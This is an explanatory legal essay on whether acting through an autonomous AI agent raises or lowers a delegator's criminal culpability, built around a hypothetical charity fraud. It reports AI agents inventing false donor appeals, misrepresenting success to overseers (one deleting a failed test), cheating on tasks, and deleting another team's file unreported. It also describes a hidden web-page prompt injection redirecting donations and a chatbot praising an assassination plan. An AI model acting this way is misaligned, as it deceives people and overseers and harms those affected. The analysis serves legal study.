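# Should acting through an autonomous AI agent raise or lower legal culpability?

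## What it means to act through an AI agent, and how law measures blame

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without someone approving each one. For example, a charity might give an agent a mailing list and a fundraising target. The delegator is the person or company that sets the agent to work, and the developer is the company that built or supplies the agent or the model it runs on. When an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it deliberately, someone has to decide what the delegator deserves. Views differ on whether acting through an agent makes the delegator more or less culpable, meaning blameworthy for the wrong. The question is new enough that Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, calls the response of prosecutors and courts uncertain.

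A conviction normally requires both a wrongful act (actus reus) and a guilty state of mind (mens rea). With an AI agent, the two can be separated, because the agent performs the act but has no mind that a court could punish, and the person who delegated the task may never have imagined that act.

### Neither a tool nor an employee

Someone who uses a tool chooses both the end and the means. A mail-merge program sends the letter its user wrote to the addresses its user supplied, so any lie in the letter is the user's. An employer who hires a fundraiser gives up some of that control. The fundraiser decides what to write, but can also refuse a dishonest order and can go to prison for obeying it. An AI agent also decides what to write, but it can't be imprisoned.

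Experiments can partly show how much of its route an agent chooses for itself. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay told an agent to build a working web server with a login system, then sabotaged the job in fifty trials with missing software, file permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. The agent never swapped its goal for a different one, even when it gave up. It almost never repeated a failed command, and instead changed its method, sometimes even its programming language. The trials with all four kinds of failure at once had the highest completion rate. Gervais and Nay think this is because small repairs were impossible in those trials, so the agent had to change its whole plan. The experiment covers a single programming task and did not measure lawbreaking, so it does not show how often an agent's chosen route is illegal. But it does support the narrower point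 that a delegator can fix the goal and still have little idea of the means. If honest appeals bring in too little money, an agent that keeps its target and varies its method could turn to dishonest ones without anyone having asked for them.

Criminal lawyers have had trouble classifying AI agents. *AI Crime*, a research project on harmful agents at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, attributes this to a habit of sorting everything into persons and things. The project would put AI agents in between. Like small children, they may do wrong intentionally and still not be blameworthy, but people can build a check on lawbreaking into an agent before it acts. Gervais and Nay take a similar position, arguing that an AI system has no legal status of its own but that its conduct often counts as somebody else's. On either account, the candidates for punishment are human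 beings and their companies. Criminal law has an old doctrine for wrongs done through a blameless go-between, called innocent agency, which may or may not cover AI agents.

### One campaign, three delegators

One example helps keep the issues separate. A delegator sets a group of AI agents to raise money. The agents send 40,000 charity appeals containing false claims and take $600,000 from 3,000 people, an average of $200 each. The example has three versions, which differ in the delegator's part but not in what happens to the donors.

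- **Version A.** The delegator ordered a fraud. The agents were to raise money for a charity that does not exist, and they wrote the appeals.
- **Version B.** The delegator only set a fundraising target. A log of the agents' work showed invented claims, and the delegator noticed the warnings in it and ignored them.
- **Version C.** The delegator gave the agents a lawful task, with reasonable checks such as a list of approved facts and a regular look at sample appeals. The agents deceived donors anyway, in a way that the delegator could not have foreseen.

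### Four states of mind

The usual American terms for a guilty mind come from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, wrote as a template for state legislatures. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) describes the Code's culpability provisions as its most significant influence on American criminal law, and section 2.02 as the central one. Some states enacted that section almost word for word. Under New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a person is guilty of murder, a felony or a misdemeanor only if they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently.

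A person acts purposely when their conscious object is to do something of a certain kind or to bring about a certain result. The delegator in version A meets this definition because their object was to deceive donors, even though they didn't choose the wording of any of the 40,000 appeals. A delegator who tells the agents to stay honest unless honest appeals fall short of the target also has the purpose to deceive, because under the Code a conditional purpose normally counts as a purpose.

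A person acts knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing, or aware that a result is practically certain to follow, whether or not they want it. Suppose the delegator in version B had opened the log, read an appeal for a children's ward that does not exist, and left the agents running because the target was close. This delegator might well prefer the claims to be true, but knows they are not. Under the Code, a person also knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is not. People therefore gain less by deliberately avoiding confirmation.

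Version B, in which the delegator notices warnings and looks no further, best fits recklessness. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A court could go further and find knowledge, depending on how many warnings there were and how detailed they were.

Negligence doesn't require awareness of the risk. A person is negligent if they should have seen a substantial and unjustifiable risk and their failure to see it was a gross departure from reasonable care. Ordinary carelessness, which is enough to lose a civil suit, does not meet this standard. If the delegator in version B had never opened the log, a court would have to consider whether a reasonable person with 40,000 appeals going out would have opened it. Version B can therefore fall under any of three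 of the four mental states, depending on what the delegator did with the log, even though the donors lose the same money in each case.

Version C falls below all four levels of culpability, because the delegator took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the deceit. Under the Code, the delegator is therefore not guilty, except of minor offences that the Code calls violations or under statutes where the legislature has plainly chosen to punish without fault.

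Under the Code, recklessness is enough when a statute names no mental state. The Code also considers the mental state for each element of an offence separately, so a person can be purposeful about one element and reckless about another. In version B, the delegator wanted the $600,000 but was only reckless about the falsehoods that produced it. Federal criminal law never adopted the Code. Most ordinary federal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, as Just Security notes, and some require wilfulness. Wire fraud, the federal charge that would fit version A, requires an intent to defraud, so version B might fall outside it.

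### Guilt, grade and sentence

Saying that the delegator deserves "less" could mean that they should be acquitted, convicted of a lesser offence, or given a shorter sentence for the same offence. These are separate decisions, and an argument that supports one may not support the others.

The first question is liability, meaning whether the delegator is guilty of any offence at all. One person can be liable for a harm while another involved in it is not. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company but charged the backup driver, who had been looking at a streaming device. In version C, nobody may be criminally liable. The donors might still get their money back, because civil law applies different rules. Gervais and Nay point out that agency law routinely binds people to acts of their agents that they neither foresaw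 nor wanted. They also note that American statutes on electronic contracts let a program bind its user with no human review at the time.

Grading then determines which offence, or which degree of it, applies. When the grade depends on the person's mental state, the Code assigns the lowest grade that their mental state on any element supports. If a state punished purposeful fraud more heavily than reckless fraud, version B would be graded as reckless, however much the delegator wanted the money.

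A judge decides the sentence only after a conviction. A sentencing enhancement, also called an aggravating circumstance, raises the penalty when some stated fact is present, and mitigation lowers it without removing guilt. Because conviction and sentencing are separate stages, someone could consistently hold that version B is a lesser offence than fraud and that using AI agents should lengthen the sentence for that lesser offence.

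### From offence level to prison range

US federal judges use the Sentencing Guidelines as the starting point for a sentence. The judge works out an offence level from 1 to 43 and a criminal history category from I to VI, then looks up the pair on a grid of 258 boxes, each giving a range in months, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* explains. For fraud, the offence level starts at 7 if the offence has a maximum term of 20 years or more, as wire fraud does, and at 6 otherwise, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Larceny, Embezzlement, and Other Forms of Theft* (2010). The judge then adds levels for the money lost. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective 1 November 2026, add 12 levels for a loss of more than $350,000 and up to $750,000. Version A therefore comes to 7 + 12 = 19 before any other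 adjustment. For a person with little or no criminal record (category I), level 19 means 30 to 37 months in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025). The range rises to 37 to 46 months at level 21 and 46 to 57 months at level 23.

Adjustments of that size are common. A false claim to be collecting for charity raises a fraud sentence because, according to the commentary in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), exploiting people's charitable impulses does a particular social harm. Samuel Cohen sold shares to a charity's patrons with false promises about their value, and the trial judge added two levels on this ground, according to the appeal opinion on FindLaw. The same addition would take version A to level 21.

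Judges must consider the sentencing range but need not follow it. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Moon Seals* (2026), a man who had threatened members of Congress faced a range of 33 to 41 months, based on offence level 20 and criminal history category I. The prosecution, the probation office and the defence all asked for probation instead. The trial judge agreed "with severe hesitation", and the defendant broke the conditions of his probation within days.

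### Harm and culpability

The score combines harm and culpability, which the example separates. The harm to donors is $600,000 in all three versions, while culpability runs from high in version A to none in version C. Harm can also change while culpability stays the same. If a spam filter had stopped most of the appeals in version A, the donors would have suffered less harm, but the delegator would be just as blameworthy.

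For some offences, the federal sentencing guidelines tie punishment directly to culpability. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's current manual, involuntary manslaughter starts at offence level 12 if the conduct was criminally negligent and level 18 if it was reckless. The victim dies in both cases, but an offender in criminal history category I faces 10 to 16 months for negligence and 27 to 33 months for recklessness, unless other adjustments apply.

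The Commission's commentary on fraud treats loss, whether caused or intended, as a measure of both the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's culpability. The Commission relied on the same assumption when it updated the loss table. A $600,000 loss used to add 14 levels and now adds 12, because the Commission reasoned that after a decade of inflation a given sum reflects somewhat less harm and less culpability than it once did. Loss seems a fair measure of blame when a swindler decides how much to steal. But when AI agents decide whom to approach and what to tell them, the total may depend heavily on choices the delegator never made, which makes it a poorer guide to the delegator's blame.

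### More or less

People who would punish the delegator more argue first that an AI agent lets one person do harm that once took a whole staff, and that it can leave investigators with little to trace. In their view, anyone who uses that power knowing that no human will approve each step has accepted the danger along with the convenience, and should answer for the harm that results.

The argument for punishing the delegator less is that they did not choose the particular act and often did not foresee it, so their intent is less closely linked to the harm than if they had acted directly ("attenuated intent"). On this view, blame should depend on what a person decided, and a longer sentence for what the agent decided would punish the delegator for bad luck.

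## Deciding whether the agent's act counts as the person's own

The delegator in version A ordered a fraud but did not write or send any of the appeals, so a prosecutor has to explain why the appeals count as the delegator's act. Courts faced this kind of question long before computers, because criminals could get a child or an unsuspecting adult to carry out the crime for them.

### Acting through someone who isn't guilty

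Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, illustrates innocent agency with an old English case, *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The wife had performed the fatal act, but she did not know about the poison, and the court convicted Saunders of murder.

A court applying the doctrine asks whether someone other than the defendant performed the forbidden act, whether that performer is free of guilt (because of age, insanity or ignorance, for example), whether the defendant caused the performer to act, and whether the defendant had the state of mind that the offence requires. If the answer is yes each time, the defendant counts as having committed the crime, not merely as having helped with it. In version A, the agents sent the appeals, they cannot be guilty of anything, they acted on the delegator's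 order, and the delegator meant to deceive.

Two American provisions put this into statutory form. 18 U.S.C. 2(b) punishes as a principal anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal offence if they or someone else did it directly. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code makes people accountable for conduct if they cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in it and have the state of mind that the offence requires. The federal wording fits AI agents better because it doesn't expressly require the act to be performed by a person. However, it requires wilfulness, whereas under the Code a delegator who was only reckless could still be liable for a crime that requires only recklessness.

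A defence lawyer could argue from the Code's wording that someone who acts through software does not act through a "person". The statute of the International Criminal Court raises the same problem, since it covers crimes committed "through another person". Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, agrees that an AI system isn't a person but thinks this hardly helps the defendant, because if the system is an instrument, its user committed the crime directly. Coco imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes hospitals and shelters, and compares this to pulling a trigger, which would also make the specialist the perpetrator in law.

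The choice of label could matter more for offences whose definitions seem to describe something a person does with their own body. Capps (2024), in *Rethinking Accomplice Liability*, considers a series of defendants who hit someone using bare fists, gloves, a baseball bat, an elaborate contraption, a programmed robot and a trained gorilla. At some point in the series, normal English no longer allows us to say that the defendant "battered" the victim. Capps argues that the reasons for criminalising the conduct are the same throughout, so the law should define battery to cover every case, and probably already does. An AI agent belongs near the gorilla, since it works out its own movements. However, every defendant in the series wanted the blow to land, just as the delegator in version A wanted donors to be deceived. The series is less helpful for version C, which is more like a gorilla that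 attacks someone without being trained to.

### Does the agent's choice break the chain?

At the third step, causation, an agent's freedom to choose might help the delegator. Under criminal law, one person doesn't usually count as the cause of another's free act. Capps (2020), in *Accomplice Liability*, gives the example of Alice, who pays Peter to move Violet's wallet into Alice's purse. On the conventional view, Peter's voluntary act comes between Alice and the theft, so Alice is guilty only as Peter's accomplice. But if Peter programs a drone to take the wallet, he commits the theft himself, because the drone does nothing voluntarily.

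The best-known explanation of this rule comes from the criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish. *Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) compares two reckless people. A driver takes a car with bald tyres and bad brakes over a mountain road in winter, skids and kills a hitchhiker. The death also depended on a sudden rainstorm, a drop in temperature and the hitchhiker's presence, but none of this makes the driver seem less guilty. A father lends his car to a daredevil son who has never learned to drive, and the son kills someone. Most people would punish the father less than the son.

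Kadish thinks the reactions differ because we see human actions as unlike anything else in nature: "human actions cause, they are not caused". He doesn't think different probabilities explain it, since the driver's accident needed several unlikely events too. On this view of human action, what the son does is his own doing, unless the father deliberately took part in it. Kadish doesn't find the view rationally convincing and suspects it is a product of evolution, but he thinks it has shaped the law.

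English courts have a formula that helps to decide whether an AI agent is more like the rainstorm or the son. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) explains that a second person's "free, deliberate and informed" intervention normally relieves the first person of responsibility. The House of Lords relied on this principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a drug user injected himself with a drug the defendant had supplied.

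An agent that gives up on honest appeals and tries false ones may meet part of this test. It has compared two methods and picked one, and it may have information showing that the claims are untrue. But its choice is hard to call free in the sense the test requires. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whose account the House of Lords cited, described the intervening actor as someone of responsible age and sound mind who replaces the defendant as the responsible party. An AI agent cannot replace anyone in this way, because no court can hold it responsible. The test also concerns an outsider who exploits a situation for their own purposes, whereas the fundraising agent is still pursuing the delegator's target.

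Capps rejects Kadish's rule and disagrees with him about hired thieves, but his view leads to the same result for AI agents. He thinks the argument that free acts have no causes confuses a sufficient cause, which fully explains an event, with a contributing cause, which only helps to bring it about. Even a free choice has contributing causes, and criminal law has never required more. If Capps is right, Alice's payment helped to cause the theft even though Peter chose freely, and a delegator's instructions can certainly help to cause what an AI agent does.

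A delegator can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that courts often decide causation on foreseeability, even when someone has clearly made a deliberate choice. In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over a former partner, who was left in constant pain and later chose euthanasia in Belgium. The Court of Appeal wanted the jury to decide whether it was reasonably foreseeable that he would take his own life, and the jury did not convict her of murder. But when a defendant intended the result, courts usually treat them as its cause even if it came about in an unforeseeable way. The delegator in version A intended the deceit, so it doesn't matter that nobody could have predicted the wording of the appeals. In version C, the deceit was neither intended nor foreseeable, so the delegator has a good argument on both causation and state of mind.

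A human outsider can also break the causal chain. Suppose a swindler hides instructions in a web page, and an agent doing honest fundraising reads the page and starts sending donations to the swindler's account. The swindler's act is free, deliberate and informed, so on the usual approach the theft is the swindler's, not the delegator's.

### Complicity and conspiracy need a second person

Treating the agent as an instrument makes the delegator the perpetrator, but it also prevents prosecutors from relying on complicity. Complicity, or aiding and abetting, makes one person liable for intentionally helping or encouraging another person's crime, and an AI agent commits no crime. *Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990) describes a less strict theory, under which an accessory can be guilty even when nobody could convict the perpetrator, as long as the perpetrator did what the law forbids. This theory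 helps when the perpetrator is a human with a personal defence, but it is doubtful that it helps with AI agents, because criminal prohibitions are addressed to people and companies.

When complicity law doesn't apply, the delegator can be easier to convict. Most American jurisdictions require an accomplice to have acted with the purpose of helping. Kadish describes *Beeman*, in which a man told two burglars about the contents and layout of his sister-in-law's home. The California Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict him for knowing about their plan, without finding that he meant to help. But recklessness alone is often enough to convict someone who causes a harm without another person's free act in between.

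If a human fundraiser replaced the agents in version B, a delegator who noticed signs that the fundraiser was lying and ignored them would probably not be an accomplice, because they did not intend to help anyone lie. With AI agents, the lies reach donors without any other person freely choosing to tell them, so the delegator's recklessness could make them liable for any offence that requires only recklessness. Wire fraud requires more than that, which limits the practical effect of the difference. But where recklessness is enough, delegating to an AI agent exposes someone to more liability than delegating to a person.

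Conspiracy law, by contrast, can leave a delegator facing fewer charges for using AI agents instead of human partners. Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, and the agreement is itself an offence. A delegator who plans the version A fraud with one human partner can be charged with conspiracy as well as fraud, but one who plans it with fifty AI agents cannot, because there is no other person to agree with. Coco finds the same limit in international law, where joint perpetration requires a common plan shared with other people.

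A delegator would also be liable for more with a human partner than with an AI agent. Kadish explains that under the American *Pinkerton* doctrine, a conspirator is guilty of any foreseeable crime that another conspirator commits to further the conspiracy. If the human partner broke into a hospital's computers to find generous donors, the delegator could be guilty of the break-in without having ordered it. If an AI agent did the same thing, the prosecutor would have to prove that the delegator caused the break-in and had the state of mind the offence requires.

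Complicity law has a similar rule for people who are already accomplices in another crime. In *Luparello*, a California case from the 1980s, the defendant told his men to get information from a man "at any cost", and one of them shot him dead. An appeal court upheld the defendant's conviction for first-degree murder, even though he had not planned a killing, because the jury could find that it was a natural consequence of the assault he had encouraged. A person could easily give an AI agent an instruction like his, but the rule applies only when there are other offenders.

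It is not obvious that the law should close this gap. Kadish criticises both rules for convicting people of crimes without the state of mind that those crimes require, and calls the complicity version essentially arbitrary. If he is right, the law is unfair to the delegator with one partner but treats the delegator with fifty agents fairly. The case is stronger for a substitute for the conspiracy charge itself, because that charge lets the police step in before anyone gets hurt, although the law of attempt may already cover a delegator who has set the agents running. The federal sentencing adjustment for leading other offenders raises a similar problem, since it too depends on other people being involved.

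### When the agent hires people

An agent can act through other people. Krook describes an agent that splits a crime into small jobs and hires a different person for each through an online labour platform. Each job looks harmless, and no worker sees the whole plan. Platforms where agents can hire people already exist. In February 2026 an agent on one called RentAHuman advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona.

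If the delegator ordered the crime, unwitting workers don't change the result much. They are innocent agents in the traditional sense, like the wife with the apple, and responsibility passes up through the AI agent to the delegator. But a worker who discovers the plan and carries on makes a free, deliberate and informed choice, so the delegator is more naturally an accomplice than a perpetrator. This usually makes no difference to the offence, because American law generally treats accomplices and perpetrators as guilty of the same crime. The prosecutor could also argue conspiracy, but would have to show an agreement between two people who may not have known of each other's existence. Krook adds that workers who suspect the truth and avoid asking questions may be guilty through wilful ignorance.

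In Krook's harder case, a user gives an agent a lawful instruction to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register the company and organise meetings. Krook concludes that there may be nobody to convict, because the user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, the agent has no guilty mind, and the workers may not have known what they were doing.

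This conclusion seems right for a user like the delegator in version C. But it assumes that a user who lacks intent has no guilty mind at all, and a user who saw signs of the scheme and let it grow might well be reckless. Krook's own proposed reforms, which include liability for recklessness and some strict liability, would reach many of these users.

### Laws against blaming the AI

Some legislators have tried to prevent defendants from blaming the AI. Utah acted first, with a provision that took effect on 1 May 2024. Under the Utah Code's *Commission of offense with aid of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a person may be found guilty if they commit an offence with the aid of generative AI, or if they intentionally prompt or otherwise cause generative AI to commit it. StateScoop reported the change in *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024).

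Under the second part of the Utah rule, a defendant can no longer argue that an AI system isn't a "person" through whom someone can act. The prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intentionally prompted or caused the offence, which is straightforward in version A. The delegator in version B gave no such prompt, and would be guilty only if their own conduct and recklessness already amounted to an offence. The delegator in version C would not be liable under either part. There probably wasn't much of a gap in the law, since ordinary principles already cover someone who orders a machine to commit a crime.

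The Utah rule may not cover every AI agent. It borrows its definition from the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which requires a system "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer". An agent that writes to donors might qualify, but one that only moves money between accounts probably doesn't. The same chapter has a broader rule, under which it is no defence that generative AI made the unlawful statement or carried out the unlawful act. That rule does not mention intention, but it applies only to statutes the state's consumer protection division enforces.

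Under California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law may be less powerful than is suggested by *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), which calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail". Its text in the California Civil Code expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Existing law also already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes in its analysis of the bill.

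If the donors in version C sued for negligence in California, the delegator could not use the defense that the agents acted on their own. The delegator would probably still win by arguing that they took reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen what happened. The donors would need another basis for their claim, such as agency law.

In September 2026, Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel announced a proposal that would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes the aim as stopping people from escaping responsibility just because they used AI to carry out a crime. On these descriptions, the proposal would remove an excuse without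 creating a new offence, so a prosecutor would still have to prove the act and state of mind that the existing offence requires.

### Punishing the AI itself

None of these laws helps with what legal scholars call a "hard AI crime", one that cannot be traced to any person's wrongdoing. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider whether the law should convict the AI itself. They argue that the idea is coherent, since the law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own, and sometimes punishes without requiring fault. A conviction could also express condemnation of the harm and encourage developers and users to take more care. But Abbott and Sarch reject the idea because it would require radical legal change and could be costly. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

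In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of a royal residence in England with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. According to Krook, Chail had told a chatbot companion about his plan, and it called the plan "very wise" and assured him that he could succeed. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been convicted as an accessory.

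Coco objects that every existing route to criminal liability needs a mental element, such as intent or recklessness, and that AI systems lack the awareness these states involve. They also cannot suffer or feel guilt, so it isn't clear how one could be punished. The comparison with companies weakens the first objection, because a company has no awareness either. It weakens the second less, because a fine on a company costs its owners money. An AI agent has no money unless someone gives it some, and a fine would then fall on that person. Krook also finds holding an AI system liable unsatisfactory on practical grounds. Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, reports on a Missouri senate bill declaring that AI systems cannot bear fault or liability.

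Punishing AI agents could also make delegators harder to convict. If the law treated an agent as an offender, a court might see its choices as free acts that break the chain of causation. The delegator would then be at most an accomplice, and in most American jurisdictions the prosecutor would have to prove that the delegator meant to help. The delegator in version B, who ignored the warnings but never wanted the lies, could escape liability even for an offence that requires only recklessness.

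## Deciding what the person intended or foresaw

Even if a court treats the agents' appeals as the delegator's own act, the prosecutor still has to prove the state of mind that the offence requires. If the delegator's aims were only loosely connected to what the agents did (attenuated intent), the charge may drop from fraud to a lesser offence, or there may be no offence at all. Attenuated intent has its biggest effect at this stage, because at sentencing it can only shorten the punishment.

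### Purpose and practical certainty

The delegator in version A committed the fraud purposely. If the agents also broke into a hospital's computers, the delegator would not necessarily have intended that. Krook thinks that a user who orders one crime is generally responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible, but not for an unrelated crime that they neither intended nor foresaw. This foresight test comes from older English law on accomplices, and the UK Supreme Court abandoned it in 2016. English courts now treat an accomplice's foresight as evidence of intention, not a substitute for it. It would be odd to apply that harsher test to someone whose only partner was a machine.

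The law sometimes treats people as intending a result they did not want. A man who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on its cargo may not want the passengers to die, but he is practically certain that they will. English lawyers call this oblique intent, and under the Model Penal Code it counts as knowledge. The statute of the International Criminal Court has a similar rule for consequences that a person knows will follow "in the ordinary course of events". Coco notes that some lawyers would apply the rule to someone who uses an AI system in an environment it wasn't trained for, where it predictably fails.

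Suppose the delegator had run the same agents with the same target a month earlier, and the agents had invented claims in every campaign. If the delegator starts them again without changing anything, the delegator is practically certain that they will lie, even while hoping they won't. A jury could also treat that certainty as evidence of an intent to defraud. The delegator in Version B lacks that certainty if the warnings in the log only suggested that some claims might be false.

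Lawyers disagree about how well users must understand an AI system before a court can find that they knew what it would do. Coco describes one view on which users should know in some detail how the system works, and another on which courts should ask what effects users expected in the setting where they used it. The second view fits the delegator's case better, because a person can know that the agents lie to donors without knowing anything about neural networks. Coco still expects the difficulty of proving awareness to prevent many prosecutions for international crimes.

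### Inferring intent from a program's design

Defendants rarely admit what they wanted, so courts usually infer it from what they did. When a program acted for the defendant, its design may be the best evidence of intent. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), commodities trader Michael Coscia had commissioned a program that placed small and large orders at the same time on opposite sides of the market. Large orders to buy make demand look strong and push the price up, so a small order to sell goes through at a better price. This is spoofing, which federal law forbids, if the trader intends to cancel the large orders before anyone can accept them. Coscia received 36 months in prison for spoofing and commodities fraud, and the Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction.

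Many traders cancel orders, so the prosecution had to show that Coscia never meant the large orders to go through. According to The Hedge Fund Journal, his program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or once the small orders had been completely filled, or when someone accepted part of a large order. The court thought these conditions strongly suggested fraudulent intent. The last condition is especially revealing, because a trader who wants to buy normally welcomes a seller. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* explains that lawful traders cancel an order only if some later condition occurs, whereas a spoofer never intends anyone to fill it.

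The prosecution had other evidence too. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017). The law firm Perkins Coie reports that other traders filled only 0.08% of Coscia's large orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

A court could examine the set-up of AI agents in the same way. Suppose the delegator never mentions lying, but tells the agents to drop any donor who asks for the charity's registration number. An honest charity would have no reason to do this, so the instruction would be good evidence of a plan to defraud.

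The comparison with Coscia does not hold if the agents made up the rule themselves. Coscia decided what his program would do, and Park turned the decision into code. An AI agent with a fundraising target might work out that donors who ask for registration numbers rarely give money, and start avoiding those donors. The campaign would look the same from outside, but the rule would not be evidence of what the delegator wanted unless the delegator saw it and left it in place. Investigators would therefore need the delegator's instructions and the agents' logs as well as the appeals.

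Peterson and Nolette, in a legal commentary on Mondaq, imagine a trading firm that tells an AI agent to maximise returns and not to break securities law. Unknown to the firm, the agent's training material includes a version of the US Code from before 2010, when Congress made spoofing explicitly illegal. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does a great deal of it. Its trading record might look just like Coscia's, but nobody asked for decoy orders, and Peterson and Nolette think no human at the firm acted knowingly or wilfully. The Hedge Fund Journal similarly warns that the Coscia decision may not support a conviction based on statistics alone, since the court also relied on other evidence.

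### Warnings and wilful blindness

The delegator in version B didn't design a fraud, so a prosecutor would have to rely on what the delegator learned from the log. Someone who sees a few warnings, guesses what the rest of the log contains and closes it may not know in the ordinary sense that the claims are false. American courts can still treat them as if they knew, under the doctrine of wilful blindness, which generally requires that the person believed there was a high probability of wrongdoing and deliberately avoided finding out.

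Alex Sarch has argued that wilful blindness can be as culpable as knowledge. Suppose two people each suspect that their AI fundraising agent is lying to donors. One reads the agent's log, finds the lies and lets it continue. The other has the log sent to a folder they never open, so that they can later deny knowing. Both are willing to let the agent deceive donors to meet their target, and it would be strange to punish the second person less for arranging not to know.

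However, some people avoid finding out because they are afraid of the answer, and would have stopped the campaign if they had read the log. They deserve blame for not looking, but they have not shown that they would knowingly cheat anyone. Wilful blindness therefore seems as culpable as knowledge in some cases, but not in all. A court can't easily tell these people from those who would have carried on, because it would have to decide what someone would have done with information they never had.

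AI agents make deliberate ignorance harder to recognise. Someone who delegates 40,000 appeals doesn't expect to read them all, so an unread log may reflect only ordinary delegation. It would be more suspicious if the delegator had switched off the logging or told the agents to stop reporting problems.

A delegator might also ask the agents whether they had been honest. Sincerely believing the answer would rule out knowledge under the Code, but the answer may be unreliable. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that models often failed to admit to cheating when questioned afterwards. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent said it had converted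 a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. A delegator who knows about such findings will have trouble persuading a jury that they simply trusted the agents, though an inexperienced delegator may well have done so.

### Fault at the moment of release

If the delegator wasn't watching when the agents lied, a court could look at an earlier decision. A driver who has a seizure isn't in control of the car when it hits someone, but if the driver knew about the seizures, a court can base a conviction on the decision to drive. Criminal lawyers call this prior fault. With AI agents, the earlier decision is the release, when the delegator chose a model, wrote the instructions, decided what the agents could access, and did or didn't arrange for someone to check their work.

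Prior fault solves a problem of timing by looking at the delegator's state of mind when they released the agents. The delegator may have had a guilty mind then, even if they were asleep, and so had none, when the agents deceived donors. Prior fault would help a prosecutor most against a delegator who never opened the log because they had decided from the start that nobody would.

But looking at an earlier moment does not make the person's state of mind any worse. Someone who releases agents hoping they will make honest appeals, but aware that they might lie, is at most reckless. Prior fault cannot turn that recklessness into the intent to defraud that wire fraud requires.

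Looking only at the release would also be too generous to some delegators. The delegator in version B might have taken reasonable precautions when starting the agents, then noticed the warnings a week later. Coco argues that, in international criminal law, a user may be guilty by omission if they realise that an AI system is acting unlawfully, have a duty to stop it, and deliberately don't. The duty is difficult to establish, since criminal law does not usually punish people for doing nothing. But a delegator who started the agents has created the danger and can probably end it by switching them off, which is a good reason for the law to impose a duty.

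### How much risk is too much?

Whether a delegator was reckless depends partly on how likely the agents were to misbehave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI evaluation company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In December 2026, it listed a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

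Suppose an agent writes and sends 400 appeals per run, so the campaign of 40,000 takes 100 runs. If the agent cheats with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it never cheats in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For GPT-6.2 Astra and 100 runs, this is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%.

| Number of runs | GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | Grok 4.7 (50.9%) |
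|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 4.1% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 8% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 55% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

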